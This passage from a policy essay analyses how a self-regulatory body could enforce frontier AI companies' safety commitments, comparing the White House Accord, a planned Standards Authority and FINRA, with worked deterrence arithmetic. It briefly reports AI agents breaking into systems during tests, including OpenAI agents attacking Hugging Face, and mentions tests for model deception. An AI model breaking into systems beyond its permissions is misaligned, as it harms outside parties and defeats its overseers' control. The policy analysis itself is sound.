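
Laws in California and the European Union now require large developers to have a framework, so from 2026 it is harder to attribute better frameworks to voluntary promises. The institute found that five companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. A useful test of voluntary promises would have to look at practices the law does not cover.

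Researchers could still get better evidence from existing records. They could ask the same 30 questions using only documents from before July 2023 to give each company a starting score. They could also compare practices a promise covers with similar ones it leaves out. The 2023 companies promised to mark AI-generated sound and images but apparently not text. If they marked only sound and images, the promise might be the reason, though images might also be easier to mark than text.

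Researchers could plan now to compare companies that signed the White House Accord with companies that did not. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the other signatories have until 31 January 2027 to put the Accord's controls in place, while Microsoft and Amazon never signed. Researchers could record which of these companies already have a board committee and an external auditor for AI safety, then check again after the deadline. If Microsoft and Amazon had added the same controls by then, the Accord would explain little of any change among the signatories.

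## What a joint body needs to make commitments hold

Six of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework, and nobody penalised them. A *self-regulatory organisation* could have. This is a body, run or funded by an industry, that sets rules for its members and can punish those that break them. To enforce its rules, it needs precise wording, access to evidence, an independent judge, a penalty and a way to give members a reason to accept the penalty instead of leaving.

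### How large a penalty has to be

In the race between developers A and B, each company earned $22 billion more by cutting safety, whatever its rival did. Suppose a joint body has a probability *p* of catching a company that cuts safety, and then fines it *F* billion dollars. Cutting safety stops paying when

$$p \times F > 22$$

The fine has to exceed $44 billion if the body catches half of all cheats, and $220 billion if it catches one in ten. The profits in the race are hypothetical, but the same condition applies to smaller gains from cheating. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework. If releasing a model a week early earns the developer $35 million, that fine won't deter it even if the state catches every breach.

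Weakness at any step of enforcement lowers *p*. Suppose the body notices 80% of breaches. Its rule forbids "inadequate" testing, so its judges find a violation in only half of those cases. Its board depends on members for money and imposes the fine in only half of the remaining cases. The chance of a fine, *p*, is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%, and the fine has to exceed $110 billion to deter a breach. If the rule instead listed the tests that a company must finish before release, the judges could always tell whether the company had done them. The chance of a fine would double to 40%, and a fine above $55 billion would be enough.

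Vague rules also lead to mistakes. If the body wrongly fines a careful company with probability *f*, being careful becomes less attractive, and the condition changes to (*p* − *f*) × *F* > 22. With a 50% chance of catching a cheat and a 10% chance of fining a careful company, the fine must exceed $55 billion, compared with $44 billion without mistakes. A careful company would then pay an average of $5.5 billion a round in mistaken fines.

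A penalty too small to deter cheating by itself can still help, because A and B will race again. Without a penalty, their pact held only if each gave the next round a weight of at least 0.58. If a cheat also pays an average fine of $10 billion before the pact collapses, its immediate gain falls from $22 billion to $12 billion, and the required weight falls to 0.43.

A member of a voluntary body can leave instead of paying a fine. If membership is worth $5 billion to a company, it won't pay a larger fine to stay, so with a 50% chance of detection, the expected penalty for cheating is at most $2.5 billion. Members could strengthen the body by depositing money that it would keep if they cheated. They would have to agree to this before they knew which of them would be tempted to cheat, and they would need good antitrust advice.

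### Evidence that members would rather hide

Heavy penalties give companies a reason to conceal their failures. Suppose the body fines a company $50 million for any serious incident, but has only a 20% chance of discovering one that the company hides. Reporting the incident costs $50 million and hiding it costs $10 million on average, so the company hides it. If the body cuts the fine to $5 million for incidents that companies report promptly, reporting costs less than hiding. Similarly, American pilots who promptly report an accidental violation can often avoid a penalty.

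The body also needs evidence that companies don't volunteer. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by three former officials and policy specialists, points out that AI companies currently grant evaluators access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing result may not get to see the next model. A body with guaranteed access would avoid this problem, but it would hold secrets from every leading developer, making it an attractive target for spies.

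Even with full access, inspectors may disagree about what they find. The three specialists note that the science of testing frontier models is not settled, and that a certificate can go out of date when the model changes. A joint body would therefore do better to start with rules about conduct, such as a requirement that companies isolate their test environments, than with a general rule that models must be safe.

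### What the White House Accord provides

The White House Accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, has more machinery for checking its signatories than the earlier joint promises. Mascellino describes the four layers of control that each company should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models don't break into technical systems or access them in unintended ways.
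2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The clause about models breaking into systems is fairly precise, and that summer's break-ins would have violated it. It also fills a gap in the 2023 promises, which said almost nothing about keeping tests from harming outsiders. The other clauses are much vaguer. An auditor can confirm that a company monitors biological risk, but can't judge whether it does enough without an agreed threshold. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so the rules could become more precise.

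The auditor's evidence goes to the company's own board committee, and none of the four layers sends it to the government, the other signatories or the public. Only the committee judges it, and a board may struggle to overrule a powerful chief executive. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, cites OpenAI, whose non-profit board was supposed to check its chief executive. The board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within a week, and most of the directors who had voted against him left.

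The Accord sets no penalty for a breach and nobody has the power to impose one, so the expected penalty, *p* × *F*, is zero however good the auditors are. In Basu's account of the signing, Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the Accord only "a start". A signatory might fear that the government would retaliate for a breach by delaying its models, as it had delayed Anthropic's in June. But the government can also delay models from companies that never signed, and it hasn't said which breaches would lead to a delay.

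The Accord may still prevent accidents that no company wants. OpenAI didn't intend its agents to attack Hugging Face, so it would have had good reason to listen to a second team that checked whether the alarms worked. Such a team might have caught the agents sooner. Internal checks are much less useful when a company's managers know about a risk and want to take it anyway.

### Where FINRA gets its power

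The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American brokerage firms, which buy and sell shares and other securities for customers. It is a private organisation funded mainly by the industry, but federal law gives it powers that no AI partnership has. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA can examine a firm's records, demand documents and testimony, and fine, suspend or expel the firm. It can also ban individual brokers from the industry.

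FINRA's fines are small compared with the sums at stake in the AI race. The largest it had imposed by 2021 was $57 million, on the share-trading app Robinhood. Expulsion is a greater threat, because an expelled firm loses the right to do most of its business. For the same reason, a firm can't escape a fine by resigning, as a member of a voluntary body could.

Suppose a similar AI regulator barred developer A from selling its new model for one round if it caught A cutting safety, so that A earned nothing. If developer B is careful, the ban would cost A $70 billion, and a chance of detection above 31% would deter A. If B cuts safety too, the ban would cost A only $32 billion, so the chance would have to exceed 69%. A sales ban can therefore replace a very large fine, but it works less well when other developers are cutting safety too.

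FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC approves most changes to FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its punishments and can inspect it. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, reasoning that the Constitution probably doesn't let a private body use that much government power unsupervised. An AI body with a legal power to shut developers out of the market would likely need a government agency to supervise it too.

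### From Hassabis's proposal to a private authority

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a FINRA for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be a standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by the industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and change. The body would choose benchmarks and set thresholds, and any model that scored above them would count as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin.

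At first, developers would voluntarily share frontier models with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous skills in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Developers would help design the tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before going on sale in the United States. If the situation were serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown.

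The voluntary stage would have the same weakness as earlier promises, but it would give companies a chance to try out the tests before passing them became compulsory. That makes sense, because a test that wrongly failed safe models would do much more damage if companies had to pass it. The risk is that the compulsory stage never arrives. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough, or by when.

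Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of the year and called his talks with the administration very positive, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Three days after he published the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. Fortune (2026) cites Bloomberg's report that the SEC would oversee the body. By September, however, Gadinis was describing a Treasury plan for a body that would report to a Treasury official.

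The federal version then stalled. According to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, the White House had drafted an executive order, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed the plan. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, also reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against such a body.

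OpenAI, Anthropic and Google went ahead by themselves. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working with the other two on Hassabis's idea for a standards body, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. It does not seem to have launched publicly by early December.

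The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would reportedly support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Specifying how to carry out the promises may be the most useful of these, because even trained researchers often disagreed about whether a company had kept its promises to the White House.

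In September, the planners also hadn't settled who could join or whether the Authority would test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some planners doubted it had the resources to do enough. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to face the first round of assessments, though they might later if their models crossed the Authority's threshold. Nobody had announced what the Authority could do to a company that broke its rules.

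| What enforcement needs | White House Accord | Planned Standards Authority | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise rule | One fairly clear rule, against models breaking into systems | Would write detailed standards | Detailed rules, most of which the SEC approves |
| Access to evidence | External auditor that the company engages | Direct testing undecided | Can demand records and testimony |
| Independent judge | Committee of the company's own board | Not announced | Hearing panels, with appeals to the SEC and the courts |
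| Penalty | None | Not announced | Fines, suspension and expulsion |
| Reason not to leave | Reputation and relations with the White House | Mainly reputation | A firm generally needs membership to deal with the public |

The Authority could give its founders a rule and possibly some evidence, but it would lack the powers under federal law that make FINRA hard to ignore. It could publish the names of companies that broke its rules or withdraw a certificate. Those penalties would matter more if insurers or large customers insisted on the certificate, but they would matter very little to a developer that had never joined.

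### Who controls the rules

Companies that pay for a standards body may use it to protect themselves, which critics call *capture*. They could write standards that require only what they already do, or that their rivals can't meet. For example, a rule that developers must monitor every user would suit Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly run their best models for customers on their own computers. A developer that lets people download its models couldn't follow that rule. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear the Authority could become a barrier to such developers.

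Zuckerberg may have opposed the body because Meta has published the weights of many of its models, or because he wanted fewer rules in general. His objection to standards set by Meta's rivals could be right even if it was self-interested.

The usual proposal for keeping companies from controlling a joint body is to put outsiders in charge. The Council on Foreign Relations specialists note that public representatives must outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board. They add that this doesn't settle the matter, because public members can develop conflicts of interest too. Companies can also gain influence through funding, even without votes. If three companies each pay a third of a $90 million budget, expelling one of them for a breach would lose the body $30 million, which might lead it to treat the breach as less serious.

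The specialists would therefore have only funders outside the industry pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, and have AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through an organisation such as MLCommons. This division looks sensible, though somebody still has to provide the outside money.

Gadinis thinks accounting has already solved the problem of making joint commitments hold. In 1973 accountants' professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards, and they ran it themselves for a quarter of a century. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's standards unless it changed. In 2001 it became an independent board whose full-time members gave up their jobs at accounting firms and were paid by a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not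 its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards.

The history offers hope that a private body can change, but less hope that it will change soon. The accountants gave up control because they wanted recognition from a regulator that could refuse it. In September 2026, the planned Authority had no such regulator to satisfy. A state that accepted its standards as proof of compliance, or an insurer that based its prices on them, could demand similar changes.

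### Who pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on a company for its income has reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year in profit from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If reporting a serious failure has a 40% chance of ending the contract, reporting it costs the auditor $4 million on average. That is twice the expected cost of hiding the failure if doing so has a 10% chance of causing a scandal that costs the auditor $20 million.

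Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest. Defenders of letting companies pay their own auditors reply that an auditor's reputation is its main asset, and that companies in many industries pay for reliable audits. This argument is stronger when failures eventually come to light. An auditor that approves false accounts may be exposed when the company runs out of money, but an auditor that overlooks a model's ability to help make weapons may never be found out.

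Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became much more honest, and the plants cut their pollution.

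An AI standards body could copy this by collecting a fee from every member and choosing the auditor itself. It would have fewer auditors to choose from, because few people can test a frontier model well and many of them work for developers. The body that certifies auditors would also need to be independent of them. According to 李, the planners discussed Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, as a possible scientific adviser, although they may not have approached everyone on their list. Her expertise would be valuable, but she shouldn't help decide whether to certify METR.

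### Whether a private body keeps the law away

Another objection is that a private body gives politicians an excuse to do nothing. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace…*, argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can form only part of AI regulation.

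A coalition of advocacy groups made a similar case in a letter to the Senate's leaders on 16 September, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI, 2026). The groups ask for safety standards that the government sets and enforces, and for compulsory, independent audits. They welcome the companies' recent voluntary promises of transparency, but warn that these reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They also don't want Congress to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

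Gadinis replies that regulation usually follows what companies have already built. In his view, the EU's AI Act copied the companies' own systems of rules, executive review and monitoring almost unchanged. If so, a private body could give legislators a draft that works, though a law based on companies' practices may also have the same gaps.

The Authority might be more likely to delay a law if it kept its findings private, because legislators would know only that the industry had an organisation working on safety. If it reported that two of its members had failed to isolate their tests, legislators would have a problem to fix and a rule to enforce.

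### Private or backed by law

A private body can be set up faster than a government regulator. The three companies hoped to create theirs within months, while Congress might take years to pass a law. A private body is also somewhat protected from politics. Gadinis argues that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, the president can dismiss the head of any federal agency except the Federal Reserve. A president could therefore use an AI regulator to punish a developer he disliked or help one he favoured. Anthropic would have particular reason to worry about this after its dispute with the Pentagon.

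Only a law can make every developer take part. A law can compel a company to open its records, keep an unsafe model off the American market, and protect members from antitrust claims when they obey it. It could also cover Meta and any foreign developer that sells in the United States. That would remove much of the advantage a careless outsider has over careful members, though not in other countries.

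A law can divide the work between companies and the government in several ways. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei favours a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, which could block models from its first day. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a regulator that takes advice from industry but sets minimum standards itself and can never lower them. In an emergency the standards didn't cover, the government could intervene at once, and a court would promptly review its action.

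Congress could also license several private bodies and protect developers that join one from some lawsuits over their users' misuse of models. This would give developers a reason to join without legally requiring them to. But they would also have a reason to choose the most lenient body, so the government would have to withdraw the licence of any body that attracted members by requiring too little.

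Congress has created an arrangement for electricity similar to the SEC's oversight of self-regulatory organisations, although Fortune describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such organisations and oversee them. American utilities set up a joint reliability council in 1968, after a large blackout, and for decades its standards were voluntary. In August 2003 another blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that companies had broken several of those standards. Two years later Congress made such standards compulsory. The industry's organisation still writes them, but a federal regulator must approve them, and companies that break them can face fines of more than $1 million a day.
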